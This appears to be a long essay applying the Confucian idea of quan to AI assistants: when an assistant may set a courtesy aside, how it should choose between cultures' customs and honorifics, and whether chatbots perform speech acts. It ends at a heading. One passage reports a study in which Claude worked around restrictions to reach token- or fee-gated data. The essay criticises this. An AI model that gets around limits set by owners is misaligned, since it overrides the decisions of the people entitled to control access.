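Someone who knows to pour the villager's wine first also has to know when to stop, for instance because the villager is choking. The early Confucians called this judgement quan (weighing). A person who weighs sets a norm aside because of the circumstances of one case, but keeps it for the next. This differs from changing a custom permanently, as with the silk cap.

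### The steelyard

The image behind quan is a steelyard, a balance with one long arm. A merchant hangs the goods near the fulcrum on one side and slides a counterweight along the other until the arm is level. If the goods hang at distance *a* from the fulcrum and the counterweight *P* is at distance *x*, the goods weigh *Px*/*a*, ignoring the weight of the arm. For example, if a 1 kg counterweight at 20 cm balances goods hanging at 5 cm, the goods weigh 4 kg. The merchant has to hang up the goods to find this out.

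*Is it Possible to be Too Yi 義?*, a discussion on the blog Warp, Weft, and Way, opens with a further interpretation of the image, in which the merchant moves the fulcrum closer to the goods when a load is too heavy for the arm. With the fulcrum 2.5 cm from the goods instead of 5, a counterweight 20 cm out means 8 kg, and the usual markings no longer apply. On this reading, the markings are like received standards, which work for everyday cases and fail for extraordinary ones. Griet Vankeerberghen, who wrote a study of the metaphor, rejects the movable fulcrum because archaeologists have not found one from the period. But hanging the goods from a different point on the arm has the same effect, so the objection matters little.

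### The drowning sister-in-law

In Mencius 4A17, Chunyu Kun, a courtier in the state of Qi, asks whether ritual forbids men and women to touch when they hand things to each other. Mencius says it does. Chunyu Kun then asks whether a man should give his hand to his drowning sister-in-law. Mencius replies that only a beast would leave her to drown. He says that not touching is ritual and that giving her a hand is quan.

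Mencius admits that the rescuer goes against the norm against touching, but he still treats the rescue as a duty. He does not dismiss the norm or add an exception to it, and it applies again once the woman is safe.

But Chunyu Kun has been setting a trap, and he now asks why Mencius doesn't reach out a hand when the whole world is drowning. Mencius had refused to call on rulers who did not treat him properly, and Chunyu Kun suggests he drop this scruple as he would drop the rule about touching. Mencius answers that one rescues a drowning world with the Way, and asks whether Chunyu Kun wants him to save the world with his hand.

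The translator James Legge could hardly see the point of this last question. Van Els (2021), in *Moral Beauty and the Beast*, explains it using another translator D. C. Lau's distinction between instrumental and constitutive means. A hand is an instrumental means of rescue because it is morally neutral and a stick might work as well. The Way is a constitutive means because a rescued world is a world that has the Way, so anyone who compromised the Way to save the world would lose what they were trying to save. Similarly, a headteacher cannot end cheating at her school by falsifying the exam results. Weighing therefore makes sense only when the norm a person gives up is not part of the good they are trying to protect.

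### Gold, feathers and a secret marriage

In 6B1 a man asks Mencius's disciple Wuluzi whether ritual is more important than food, and then whether it is more important than sex. Wuluzi says yes to both. The man then asks what he should do if keeping to ritual meant starving, or if he could marry only by skipping the ceremony in which the groom fetches the bride. Wuluzi has no answer and goes to Mencius.

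Mencius points out that when people say gold is heavier than feathers, they don't mean that a buckle's worth of gold is heavier than a cartload of feathers. Similarly, ritual may matter more than food in general, but a minor ritual matters less than a man's last chance of a meal. Deciding a particular case therefore requires asking how much of each value is at stake, as well as which value generally ranks higher.

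Mencius then tells Wuluzi to ask the man whether he would twist his elder brother's arm to get food, or climb the neighbour's wall and drag off his daughter to get a wife. He expects the man to say no to both. That answer is obvious for the daughter, but many people would twist an arm rather than starve. In both examples someone else also gets hurt, unlike in the missed ceremony, though Mencius does not mention this difference. Weighing needs against norms on a single scale would miss it, because who bears the loss matters as well as its size.

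The case in 5A2 involves no emergency. Shun, a legendary sage-king, married without telling his parents, although the Book of Poetry says that a man must tell them. Mencius explains that they would have forbidden the match. Shun would then have had to give up a fundamental human relationship, and he would have resented them for it. His parents were unusually cruel, and in the same passage they set fire to a storehouse while he is repairing its roof.

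Shun's case is the most dangerous precedent of the three. The man at the river could explain himself to anyone, but Shun kept quiet because he knew the answer would be no, and almost anyone who gets around a refusal could give the same reason.

In 7A26 Mencius contrasts Yangzi, who would not pluck out a single hair to benefit the world, with Mozi, who would wear himself out from head to heel to do so. A third man, Zimo, holds to the middle. Mencius thinks Zimo is closer to the truth, but says that holding to the middle without weighing circumstances is no different from holding to one extreme. An assistant that is moderately formal with everyone is also following a fixed rule, even though the rule is a compromise, and it will be too stiff for Dan and too casual for Dr Osei.

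### Does quan break li or fulfil it?

Scholars disagree about what happens to li when a person weighs correctly. On one reading, a person exercising quan breaks a valid norm for a weightier reason. Mencius's contrast between ritual and quan in 4A17 supports this reading. The philosopher Kwong-loi Shun holds that other considerations can override li but never yi (rightness). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mencius* likewise describes the demands of ritual as legitimate but not categorical, since more pressing obligations can override them. It adds that knowing when to violate ritual is a matter of wisdom.

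On the other reading, quan shows what li required all along. In *Is it Possible to be Too Yi 義?*, Stephen Angle separates li as a code from li as a virtue. The man at the river breaks the code, but Angle finds it much less clear that he violates the virtue, because he still cares about decorum and would not, for example, strip naked for no reason. Mencius says the exemplary person (junzi) regards Shun's marrying without telling his parents as equivalent to having told them (4A26). The Neo-Confucian Zhu Xi held that rightness covers both keeping to the standard and weighing, and even argued that proper weighing adheres to the standard.

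If the rescuer broke a valid norm by taking his sister-in-law's hand, he should let go once she is safe, and he may owe his brother an explanation, but he has nothing to explain if li required him to take it.

Whether a norm still stands when someone makes an exception to it also affects whether others can check that person's judgment. Suppose a developer reads a thousand conversations in which an assistant dropped its usual courtesy. If the norm still stood, each case is a departure that needs a reason. If every good exception counts as what courtesy really meant, the developer has no fixed standard to compare the cases against, and a lapse is easy to redescribe as a deeper kind of politeness.

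Angle's reading better explains how people recognise an exception. A man who knows that the rule against touching expresses respect between in-laws can see that letting one of them drown would express none. The two readings are compatible if quan breaks a particular form while serving the respect behind it. For an AI assistant, it seems safer to describe such an exception as a departure from the rule.

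### Limits on weighing

In 3B1 Chen Dai tells Mencius that refusing to call on rulers is narrow-minded, and quotes a saying that by bending a foot one can straighten a yard. Mencius answers with the story of Wang Liang, a famous charioteer. Wang Liang drove by the rules for an archer named Xi, who caught nothing all day. When Wang Liang bent the rules, Xi caught ten birds in a morning. Xi's patron, Zhao Jianzi, then offered Wang Liang a permanent job as Xi's driver, but he refused. Mencius adds that nobody who bends himself can straighten others. The man at the river bends a rule without changing his character, whereas a charioteer who took this job would make cheating his regular work.

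The hardest passage is 7B23. During a famine in Qi, people expect Mencius to ask the king again to open the granary. Mencius says that if he did, he would be acting like Feng Fu, a tiger catcher who had become a gentleman. Out in the country, Feng Fu met a crowd that had cornered a tiger. He rolled up his sleeves and got down from his carriage, which delighted the crowd and made the other gentlemen laugh.

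Van Els asks why quan does not apply here, since starvation seems to outweigh embarrassment as clearly as drowning outweighs a rule about touching. He answers that quan can suspend a particular moral or ritual rule, but not the Way or the integrity of the person who embodies it. The king had learned nothing from Mencius's first plea. An adviser who kept repeating ignored advice would lose his credibility and his chance of helping more people later.

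This reading fits 3B1 and the reply to Chunyu Kun, but the passage never says that Mencius refused, and the translator Irene Bloom thinks he expected the king to turn him down. If van Els is right, Mencius protected his standing at the expense of starving people, which makes him hard to admire. An AI assistant has even less excuse for putting its dignity ahead of someone's life.

Confucius thought that few people can be trusted to weigh circumstances. In Analects 9.30 he says that someone you can study with may not be able to travel the Way with you, someone who can travel it may not be able to take a stand with you, and someone who can take a stand may not be able to weigh with you. Yet Mencius says that anyone who leaves the woman to drown is a beast, so he must think that ordinary people can recognise that case as an exception. Confucius presumably had harder cases in mind.

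The most explicit conditions come from the Gongyang commentary on the Spring and Autumn Annals, a chronicle of the state of Lu. The passage, 中國哲學書電子化計劃's *桓公十一年* (the Chinese Text Project's page for the eleventh year of Duke Huan), concerns Zhai Zhong, chief minister of Zheng. In 701 BCE the state of Song captured him and demanded that he expel his ruler, Hu, and install Hu's rival, Tu. If he refused, Hu would die and Zheng would fall. If he agreed, both would survive, and he might later be able to bring Hu back. The commentator praises him for understanding quan, which he defines as going against the standing norm with a good result, and sets three conditions:

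- Nobody may use quan except where death or ruin threatens.
- The person who uses it accepts loss or disgrace for himself.
- He does not harm others. An exemplary person would not kill someone else to stay alive, or destroy another state to preserve his own.

The man at the river meets all three conditions. Shun's marriage fails the first, unless the end of a family line counts as ruin. Even Zhai Zhong has trouble meeting the third, because Hu lost his throne and fled to another state. The commentator probably meant that nobody may save himself by sacrificing someone else, since few real emergencies leave everyone else unharmed. Mencius would have agreed with that much, since he says in 2A2 that no sage would kill one innocent person, even to gain the whole world.

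### A procedure for an assistant

A developer could turn these passages into a procedure for an assistant that is thinking of setting a courtesy aside:

1. Find out whose norm it is. The assistant may weigh the ordinary conventions of conversation. If a developer, a company or the owner of a computer system has set a limit, the assistant may object or ask, but it may not set the limit aside.
2. Ask what keeping the norm would cost in this case. Unless someone could die or suffer serious harm, keep it.
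3. Look for a way to prevent the harm within the norm, as a man with a long stick could rescue his sister-in-law without touching her.
4. If there is none, depart only as far as necessary.
5. Let the cost of a mistake fall on the assistant as far as possible, and never harm one person to benefit another.
6. Be open about the departure, and then return to the norm.

Suppose a retired professor, Dr Rao, asks an assistant to help him decline an invitation. He writes that he would be most grateful for its kind assistance. He apologises for his typing, explaining that his right hand has been weak since breakfast, and adds that his wife tells him he is slurring his words.

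In this register, it is polite to deal with the request first, to avoid remarks about an older man's body, and not to give him orders. An assistant that only matched his tone might edit the letter and then add that he may perhaps wish to mention his hand to his doctor. Dr Rao would reasonably conclude that the problem could wait. But sudden weakness on one side and slurred speech are warning signs of a stroke, and treatment works best when it starts early.

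The norm here is ordinary courtesy, and a life may be at stake. A gentle hint might not get Dr Rao to the telephone, so the assistant has no adequate way to help him that keeps fully to the usual courtesy. It should begin: "Dr Rao, please call an ambulance now, or ask your wife to. Sudden weakness in one hand and slurred speech can be signs of a stroke. Tell the crew when it started. The letter can wait." This drops the hedging and the usual order of business but keeps his title and the "please". The assistant uses the phrase "can be signs" because claiming certainty to frighten him into calling would be bending oneself in the sense of 3B1. When he writes again, the assistant can return to his register and to the letter.

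If Dr Rao only has a trapped nerve, a blunt warning will make the assistant look alarmist, waste his morning and send an ambulance crew on a needless journey. Let *p* be the probability of a real emergency, *L* the harm of failing to warn him and *c* the harm of a false alarm. The warning is worthwhile when *pL* is greater than (1 − *p*)*c*. If a missed stroke is a thousand times as bad as a false alarm, *p* only has to be above about 0.1 per cent, and his symptoms easily pass that. If he had mentioned a stiff knee, where saying nothing might do twice the harm of a false alarm, *p* would have to be above one third. In that case, the assistant could finish the letter and ask politely about the knee.

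### Too many exceptions

One objection is that a system allowed to make exceptions will make too many. A person may pull someone out of a river once in a lifetime, while a model handles millions of conversations. Suppose one conversation in 10,000 contains a real emergency. The model detects 99 per cent of these emergencies but also mistakes 1 per cent of ordinary conversations for emergencies. In a million conversations it will make 99 justified exceptions and 9,999 unjustified ones, so about 99 per cent of its exceptions will be mistakes.

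People will also invent emergencies, since anyone who wants something from the model can claim that somebody is drowning. A model's own fluent reasoning may also lead it to conclude, much as Chunyu Kun argued to Mencius, that the whole world is drowning and no norm applies.

The objection is strong enough to limit what a model may weigh. If the exception is a blunt sentence, 9,999 mistakes are a nuisance, though users may start to ignore the warnings, and someone who fakes an emergency gains only a brusque reply. If the exception means disclosing a patient's records, even a few mistakes would be too many. Developers should write and test fixed rules for emergencies they can foresee, such as the signs of a stroke. The model should weigh circumstances only when no rule covers the case and the case is as clear as the one at the river.

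A model's discretion over manners does not extend to limits that other people have set. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes cases, with minimal real-world impact, in which Claude worked around restrictions, for example to reach data that required a token or a fee. An owner who charges a fee has already decided who may have the data, so Shun's reason, that the owner would have said no, does not justify getting around it. People who set limits also have to provide for emergencies. A company that restricts its assistant to billing questions should still instruct it to tell a customer with stroke symptoms to call an ambulance.

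## Whose customs an AI system should follow

The assistant that interrupted Dr Rao could identify the courtesy it was setting aside, but often an assistant cannot. The early Confucians wrote mainly for people who mourned, dressed and greeted their elders in similar ways. One AI system may serve users in Busan, Lagos and Rotterdam on the same afternoon, and some of the messages it drafts are sent between these cities.

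### Shared forms or shared values

Flanagan (2019), in *Modern Times and Modern Rites*, asks whether a multicultural liberal society needs shared li or only shared values. Xunzi thought that ritual works best when the whole society follows it, with the state enforcing it if necessary. Liberals tend to think that people can live together peacefully if they agree on basic values, whatever their manners. Flanagan grants that this may be true, but he thinks a society without shared li could lose something, because rites can bring order, harmony and beauty, mark the events that matter, and shape how people feel about them.

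Flanagan argues for pluralism, using funerals as his main example. The Confucian buries a parent with family treasures and mourns for three years. The Mohist buries the body respectfully and goes back to work, and the Daoist accepts the death as he accepts the change of seasons. Each can defend his practice only with assumptions that the others reject. Yet all three recognise the dead person as beloved and mark the death with respect. Flanagan concludes that people should meet unfamiliar rites with tolerance, patience and negotiation. He compares the varieties of li in a modern city to ethnic restaurants on the same avenue.

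The comparison suits funerals, which a community can hold largely for itself, but it suits greetings less well, because the two people may come from different communities. Flanagan admits that when people who bump fists meet people who shake hands, they need some "higher order li" to avoid confusion, but he does not say what it would contain. An assistant that writes to and for strangers needs something similar. It could use one neutral manner for everyone, follow the user's own custom, follow the custom of the setting, or ask.

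### One neutral manner

If a model uses one manner with everyone, its developer can test that manner thoroughly, and its replies do not depend on guesses about who the user is. Users named Fatima and Fiona get the same reply to the same question. According to Leibo and colleagues, chatbots drifted towards this policy because they often have no information about who is writing, why, or whether a whole room is reading the answer, so the safest language is the blandest, like that of a corporate helpline.

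Some languages have no neutral way to refer to a person. According to *Women, Infamous, and Exotic Beings* (2025), a study of honorifics, formal writing in Bengali and Hindi requires a choice between honorific and plain forms even for people the writer only mentions. A Bengali biography refers to its subject either as *tini*, with a matching verb form, or by a plainer pronoun with a different verb form. A model summarising a schoolteacher's life in Bengali therefore has to choose how much respect to show her within the first sentence or two.

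Even when a plain manner is available, it is closer to some people's customs than to others'. In *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances*, Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha (2024) asked 118 people in India and the United States to write about their own cultures, with and without AI suggestions. The suggestions improved the Americans' efficiency more than the Indians', and moved the Indians' writing towards Western styles. Current models may lean less towards the West than the one in this experiment, but people now have assistants draft whole letters, which leaves less of their own wording.

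### The user's own custom

If an assistant follows the user's own customs, the user doesn't have to learn new ones to understand it. It would address an elderly woman in Dhaka as *apni*, the respectful form of "you", without her having to ask. But a user's customs are hard to identify, because users seldom say what they are.

A user's name may mislead an AI system about whose customs to follow. *The Prompt Makes the Person(a)* (2025) compared ways of telling a model to answer as a member of a particular group. Giving it a surname showed promise as a way to reduce bias, but the models sometimes misread the surnames, and the study calls names "potentially useful but ethically fraught". A model that misreads a name when playing a character could also misread a user's name. *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (2026) reports that findings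 about bias vary with the clue used, so a developer who tests an assistant with names and finds no bias may still find some when users mention where they live.

Stereotypes can also compete with what users say about themselves. *Reading Between the Prompts* (2025) tested conversations in which users stated one age but the other clues were stereotypical of another. When users said they were teenagers but the clues were stereotypical of children, a probe of the model's internal state recovered the stated age 77.5 per cent of the time, a drop of about 20 points. The model still gave the stated age every time it was asked directly, so a developer who only asked the model about its user would have missed the effect.

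The language of the conversation is a stronger clue, since taarof scores rose in Persian, but many people who write in English follow other customs. Telling the model about the user's culture is an imperfect substitute for writing in its language. *Personas Differ from Native-Language Generation* (2026) finds that models give different interpersonal advice when they adopt a persona than when they write in the native language.

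Even an accurate guess about a user's ancestry may point to customs the family no longer follows. According to *Qu Li II*, a chapter of the Book of Rites, a gentleman living in another state should keep the sacrifices, mourning dress and wailing positions of his old one. After three generations, if his family no longer has ties to the old court, a descendant who gains office should follow the customs of the new state. A surname can easily last longer than three generations. Confucius says in Analects 2.24 that sacrificing to spirits that are not one's own is toadying. An assistant that adds religious phrases to its replies because a user's surname sounds Muslim does something similar.

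Users can state their preferences so that an AI system doesn't have to guess which customs to follow, but this only works for their own conversations. Leibo and colleagues point out that when someone's customised assistant deals with another person, what is appropriate depends on the group's norms. For example, a user who likes being insulted can ask the assistant to insult him, but his preference doesn't determine how it should address his landlord.

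### The custom of the setting

The Book of Rites advises travellers to ask what a state prohibits when they cross its border, to ask about its customs once inside, and to ask at the door of a house which names to avoid (Legge's translation, *Text of Confucianism Part 01*, 1879). An AI assistant in a law court, clinic or school could likewise follow the customs of that place, which the organisation that deploys it knows and can supply. Leibo and colleagues recommend starting with public context of this sort, such as the kind of app the model is running in, before using sensitive data such as a user's age, gender or race.

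This policy also prevents conflicts. Flanagan mentions a coffee queue, where customers could be served in order of arrival or elders could go first. If each customer follows their own family's custom, two people will both expect to be served next.

However, a setting's customs are often those of whoever has power there. Flanagan describes an unspoken rule that if you want something from someone richer or more powerful, you adopt their norms of greeting, dress and respect. This is usually good advice for a job applicant. But an assistant that applies it to every application, rent request and visa letter makes the weaker party adjust each time, and the stronger party may never learn that there was another way to write. Many exchanges also have no obvious setting, such as an email between two companies in different countries.

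### Asking

In Analects 3.15, Confucius enters the Grand Temple and asks about every matter. Someone sneers that this son of a man from Zou can hardly know li if he has to ask. Confucius replies, "That is li." Eno explains that people in Lu, Confucius's home state, saw themselves as keepers of Zhou custom, and that Zou had until recently lain outside that culture. The critic treats li as knowledge that insiders have. Confucius, who might have asked even where he knew the answer, considers the questions part of the rite, presumably because they show respect to the temple and those who look after it.

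An assistant that asks can rely on a person who knows instead of guessing at someone's identity. Asking is also the best candidate for Flanagan's higher-order li, since two people can ask each other questions before they share any other custom. But questions have their own customs, too. According to *Qu Li I*, another chapter of the Book of Rites, answering an elder's question without first politely declining is contrary to li.

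Asking the user can also cause problems. Confucius asked his questions while visiting one temple, whereas a user who wants a two-line email will not answer a long series of them. Some questions offend, such as asking for someone's religion before suggesting a recipe. Others break the custom they are about, as when a host stops practising taarof by asking whether a guest's refusal is sincere or only taarof. The user may also not know the answer, particularly when the letter is going to a stranger.

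An assistant can avoid much of this by asking about the relationship instead of the person's identity. "How do you usually address her?" is more useful than "Is she Korean?" and doesn't put her in a category. The assistant should ask when the answer would change the wording and a mistake would be hard to undo, as in a letter that can't be taken back once sent. Otherwise, it seems best to start with the custom of the setting, adopt any preferences the user states, and use the plain manner only when it knows nothing else.

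### Rank and seniority in one letter

These policies conflict most over deference, because cultures differ in how openly people mark rank. In *Relational Norms for Human-AI Cooperation*, Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2025) suggest that people everywhere expect respect for legitimate authority that is not abused, but that what counts as respectful varies between societies and over time.

Korean marks the difference in its verb endings. *Building Korean linguistic resource for NLU data generation* (2026), which concerns a banking assistant, lists six speech styles. Four depend on the social positions of speaker and hearer, and two are for people on fairly close terms. Two of the formal styles are becoming rare. *LoCar* (2026), an evaluation of assistants in cars, uses the three styles most common today: *hapsyo*, for people meeting for the first time or for showing high respect; *haeyo*,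 for most everyday conversation; and *hae*, for close friends and family.

Suppose Marieke Visser, a young engineer in Rotterdam, asks an assistant to translate a note into Korean for Yoon Jae-ho, a director in his sixties at a supplier in Busan. They have never met. Her note reads: "Hi Jae-ho, the valves are two weeks late and it's costing us money. When do they ship? Marieke."

Marieke expects a business message to be short and friendly. Director Yoon probably expects a stranger to use his title and introduce herself. If the assistant carried her breezy tone straight over into *hae*, she would be addressing him like a close friend. The assistant should use *hapsyo*, with wording that comes out in English roughly as follows:

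"Dear Director Yoon, I am Marieke Visser, an engineer in Rotterdam. I am writing about our valves, which are now two weeks late. The delay is costing us money. May I ask when you expect to ship them? Yours respectfully, Marieke Visser."

The draft changes the address, the order and the verb endings, but keeps the delay, the cost and the question. Leaving out the cost to be polite would have changed Marieke's message. The assistant also should not invent thanks for the supplier's hard work or have her apologise for writing. It should tell her in a sentence or two that it has used his title and a formal style, because she cannot see this in the Korean. If she answers that he signs his emails "Jae-ho" and has invited her to do the same, her original greeting was right. If she simply prefers to be blunt, the assistant can warn her once how the note may sound and then write it her way, since she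 is the one sending it.

The sender should decide what the letter says, and the recipient's customs should guide its form, whichever direction the letter travels. If Director Yoon has an assistant draft his reply in English and begins with three paragraphs of good wishes, the assistant could suggest moving the shipping date nearer the top. An assistant that adapted his letters to Rotterdam but never the customer's letters to Busan would be imposing the customer's manners on the supplier. Developers can check for this by swapping sender and recipient in test letters.

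If Marieke also sends her manager a copy of the letter with an English translation, he may think she is grovelling. The best solution is probably a separate, plainer note to him. Confucius similarly complains in Analects 3.18 that anyone who served his lord with full li would look like a toady. In the next passage he adds that a lord should direct his minister with li, so the senior person owes courtesy as well. An assistant drafting Director Yoon's messages to his junior staff should not assume that only the staff have to be polite.

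### Models that communities adjust themselves

Leibo and colleagues doubt that one company can settle such questions for everyone. They propose that a provider supply a base model, which communities and app developers copy and adapt. The provider remains responsible for basic safety, ethical and legal safeguards, while each community decides the finer points of what is appropriate. A community can write rules into the model's instructions or retrain the model on its own examples. The model could also keep learning from approval and criticism, including how members correct one another and what moderators have punished.

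The model would then get its corrections from people who live with the custom. Bangla speakers, for example, could teach it when *apni* is too formal, a mistake that a distant company might never notice. The proposal may also protect privacy, because a model in a forum that users chose for Bangla speakers does not have to infer anyone's background.

Leibo and colleagues discuss several serious risks. They see no single answer to when a provider should intervene if, for example, an extremist network instructs its model to deny the Holocaust. In a community that shares a model, everyone benefits from careful feedback, but each member would rather leave the work to others. Members who dislike the result could move elsewhere, which might push communities to improve, but leaving is hard if all their friends stay. Users may also train a model badly on purpose, as in 2016, when a coordinated group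 taught Microsoft's chatbot Tay to produce offensive language. Leibo and colleagues suggest that a model learn a new norm immediately but not use it until the norm has passed stress tests.

Another problem is that the members who correct the model most often may not speak for the whole community. If they are its moderators or elders, the model will learn their view of what younger people or women owe them. The proposal also helps least with letters between communities. Models trained in Rotterdam and Busan would give confident but conflicting answers about Marieke's letter.

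### New customs between people and machines

An assistant and its user have no established custom to follow when they talk to each other, and customs borrowed from human relationships may fit badly. For example, an assistant that followed the rule about declining before answering an elder would begin every reply to an older user by saying it was not competent to answer.

Earp and colleagues start from the relationships that AI systems imitate. In their model, human relationships serve four functions to different degrees: care, transaction, hierarchy and mating. Friends help each other when needed without keeping track of who owes what, while a shopkeeper and a customer expect a fair exchange. So when a lonely user confides in a chatbot, a mathematics tutor can reasonably decline to discuss his personal life, but the same refusal would be a serious failure in a wellness app.

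The model describes what people expect, and Earp and colleagues say that it does not show which expectations are good. They also give reasons why human norms may not apply to AI systems. An AI system does not tire, and they assume that current systems have no feelings or welfare. An AI system can carry out instructions promptly and politely, but a good subordinate must also refuse an unethical order and take responsibility for refusing. Earp and colleagues leave open whether an AI teacher could have real authority over a class, though pupils might come to feel obliged to obey a competent one.

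The company that provides the system is usually involved too. Earp and colleagues compare it to parents who hire a nanny. If the nanny has to leave, caring parents will prepare the child, but a company has no such built-in concern for its users. Some users of the companion app Replika were distressed when an update stopped it from responding to sexual advances. The company may have had good reasons for the change, but a decent custom would be to give users notice and time to say goodbye. People have already begun to invent rites of this kind, such as the funerals for robot companions in Japan that Earp and colleagues mention.

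It is less clear what courtesy people owe to machines. Some researchers think users should say "please" to voice assistants so they don't become ruder to each other, but Earp and colleagues cite a 2019 study that found no such influence. They also note that Confucians have a reason for caution, because a machine without real feeling could disturb the relationships they care about most, such as those between parent and child or between friends.

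Zou Zhendong of Xiamen University made a more explicitly Confucian proposal at a conference in October 2026, described in Zhao Wenjuan's Fujian Daily report *“对话框里”，用朱子礼序建立边界感* (2026). The Neo-Confucian Zhu Xi compiled a book of family rituals because the family was the smallest unit of social order, where everyone's dealings with the world began. Zou thinks the chat window has now taken the family's place, since people conduct work, friendship and family life through it. He wants a new ritual order there, with boundaries for data, algorithms and attention. The most important boundary would separate what people may hand to machines from what must stay within human relationships.

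Zou takes two virtues from Zhu Xi. *Zhong*, doing one's utmost, means that a person who uses AI to write remains responsible for the final judgement. *Shu*, extending one's own feelings to others, means treating the other party well, whether a person or a machine without self-awareness. He regards the machine as a tool that cannot bear moral responsibility.

Zou probably exaggerates when he says that the chat window has replaced the family, because children still learn their first manners from people. He also describes the boundaries more clearly than the forms that would mark them, and li needs forms that people can see and practise. An assistant could mark his last boundary, for example, by leaving a blank line in a condolence letter it drafts for the sender to fill in.

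## Ritual words as acts: greetings, thanks, apologies and promises

When an assistant leaves a blank line in a condolence letter, the sender can add what the assistant cannot say for him. But assistants also offer greetings, thanks, apologies and promises of their own. When people say such words to each other, they perform an act by saying them, and whether a chatbot does the same depends on what each act requires.

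### Austin's conditions

Austin (1962), in *How to Do Things with Words*, calls an utterance performative if saying it is performing an action, or part of performing one. His examples include "I name this ship the *Queen Elizabeth*" and "I bet you sixpence it will rain tomorrow." Neither is true or false, because a person who says "I bet" is making a bet, not reporting one. The circumstances must also be right, since nobody can bet on a race that is already over. Austin lists six requirements for the act to go well, now known as felicity conditions.

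| Condition | Example of failure | Result |
|---|---|---|
| There is an accepted procedure for the act | A husband says "I divorce you" where people do not accept this as a way to divorce | Misfire |
| The people and circumstances are right for it | The purser conducts a wedding at sea instead of the captain | Misfire |
| Everyone carries it out correctly | Someone gets the formula wrong | Misfire |
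| Everyone completes it | Nobody takes up the offer of a bet | Misfire |
| The participants have the thoughts, feelings or intentions it calls for | Someone promises without meaning to keep the promise | Abuse |
| They act accordingly afterwards | Someone promises sincerely and then does nothing | Abuse |

In a misfire the act fails, so the couple the purser tried to marry are not married. In an abuse the act takes effect but is hollow. Austin insists that a man who promises in bad faith has still promised. He cites Hippolytus, in Euripides' play, who says that his tongue swore but his heart did not. If promising were an inner act, this would be a good excuse for every cheat. Austin prefers the saying that "our word is our bond".

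On Austin's account, Hippolytus promised even though he did not intend to keep his word. A chatbot's lack of intentions, which people often cite to argue that its promises are empty, would therefore not by itself make them misfire. To show that they misfire, a critic has to show either that a chatbot is the wrong kind of speaker or that no accepted procedure covers machines. Austin thinks the choice between these two diagnoses can be arbitrary. When a saint baptises penguins, for example, we could say that penguins are unsuitable for baptism or that there is no procedure for baptising anything but people.

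He also sets aside words spoken by an actor on stage or written in a poem, which are hollow in their own way. He points out that all ritual and ceremonial acts, including those without words, can go wrong in these ways.

### Fingarette's handshake

*Human Community as Holy Rite* (Fingarette, 1966) used Austin's idea to interpret the Analects, and Fingarette developed the reading in *Confucius: The Secular as Sacred* (1972). His best-known example is a handshake. Someone sees an acquaintance in the street, smiles, walks over and holds out a hand. The other person turns, smiles back and raises a hand too, without being ordered or forced to. Fingarette calls this power of ceremony "magic" and thinks Confucius saw it as the essence of human virtue. In Analects 15.5, the sage-king Shun governs simply by facing south in the ruler's reverent posture.

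A handshake is a greeting because both people know the custom and take part in it. Fingarette therefore locates the force of ritual in the shared act. He thinks we would miss the greeting if we only described the bodily movements or looked for a private mental event behind them. He does not mean that any mechanical performance will do. A handshake can be slick and lifeless, but people can notice this in the handshake itself, for instance from a limp grip or a glance over the other person's shoulder.

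In the book he goes further and denies that ren (humaneness) is an inner state. Critics such as Benjamin Schwartz and Edward Slingerland object that this removes an inner life that the Analects plainly describes. In 4.17 Confucius tells people who meet someone unworthy to look within themselves. In 5.27 he despairs of finding anyone who can see his own faults and accuse himself inwardly. When Zaiwo wants to shorten the mourning for parents, Confucius asks whether he would feel at ease eating fine rice and wearing brocade so soon, a question no onlooker could answer for him (17.21). In *Virtue Ethics, the Analects, and the Problem of Commensurability*, Slingerland counts the performative theory among several Western models that each clarify part of the text but leave something out.

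The handshake may also be too ordinary an example. The translator Arthur Waley, whom Fingarette cites, thought Confucius credited magic power only to the rites of a divinely appointed ruler. If Waley was right, Confucius would not have credited a handshake in the street with that power.

Nam (2017), in *Li (禮), or Ritual Propriety*, keeps more of both the outer and inner sides of li by describing it as "the outside of an inside". Nam grants that Confucius seldom discusses the mind directly, and counts only six uses of the word *xin* (mind) in the Analects. But passages 12.20 and 20.3 assume that people can come to know others from their words and faces. They can do so only if words and faces normally express a mind, as sounds normally carry a meaning. With a chatbot, we can no longer safely infer a courteous mind from courteous words.

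The critics are right about the Analects, but their objection is weaker against what Fingarette says about greetings. A bored host who shakes a guest's hand has still greeted the guest, though the greeting may be worth less without the feeling.

### Whether language models perform speech acts

Speech acts are acts that people perform by speaking, such as asserting, requesting and promising. According to *Pragmatics beyond humans* (2025), writers in general discussions of language models have mostly argued that the models cannot perform speech acts, or can perform only assertions.

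Tiehen (2026), in *LLMs Lack a Theory of Mind and So Can't Perform Speech Acts*, argues for the sceptical view in three steps. A model trained on text learns which things go together, but not what causes what. Understanding minds requires a grasp of causes, for example that fear makes people run away. To perform a speech act, a speaker must intend the listener to recognise that very intention, which requires understanding minds. Tiehen imagines a "prayer parrot", a chatbot that answers prayer requests for a church in Murcia, Spain. Whenever someone mentions a drought, it writes "Please God, make it rain", as a member of staff might, but it has no notion that anyone could hear the request and act on it.

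Tiehen takes the first step of his argument from the computer scientist Judea Pearl and acknowledges that other researchers dispute it. The step looks weaker now that developers also train models by trial and error, because a model that changes a program and sees what happens is doing more than observing correlations. Tiehen also concedes that his conclusion may not follow if speech acts depend on convention. P. F. Strawson, whose account he adapts, thought that highly formal acts, such as an umpire giving a batsman out, depend mostly on convention. "Good morning" seems closer to the umpire's call than to a subtle hint, so Tiehen's argument is weaker against greetings than against assertions.

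In *LLMs and the ZPD* (2026), an utterance counts as an act largely because of how people respond to it. In its example, a cry is a speech act only because others notice it and connect it with the practice of climbing trees to escape cheetahs. *The Polite Liar* (2025) treats a model's statements as real assertions. A model that writes "The meeting is at 3 PM" without access to a calendar presents itself as knowing the time, and the user relies on the statement. This view makes the fault easy to explain, because the model has made a commitment it cannot back.

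*Assertion and Belief* (2026) tested 12 models on sentences such as "It is raining, but I don't believe it is." The models followed a norm of assertion when producing statements. They mostly judged correctly that something was wrong when other speakers said such sentences, but their reasoning relied on a remembered rule and not on what the speaker must have in mind. The experiment did not cover promises or apologies, but it suggests that models can keep to the form of a speech act without working out what the act requires of the person who performs it.

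### Greetings and thanks

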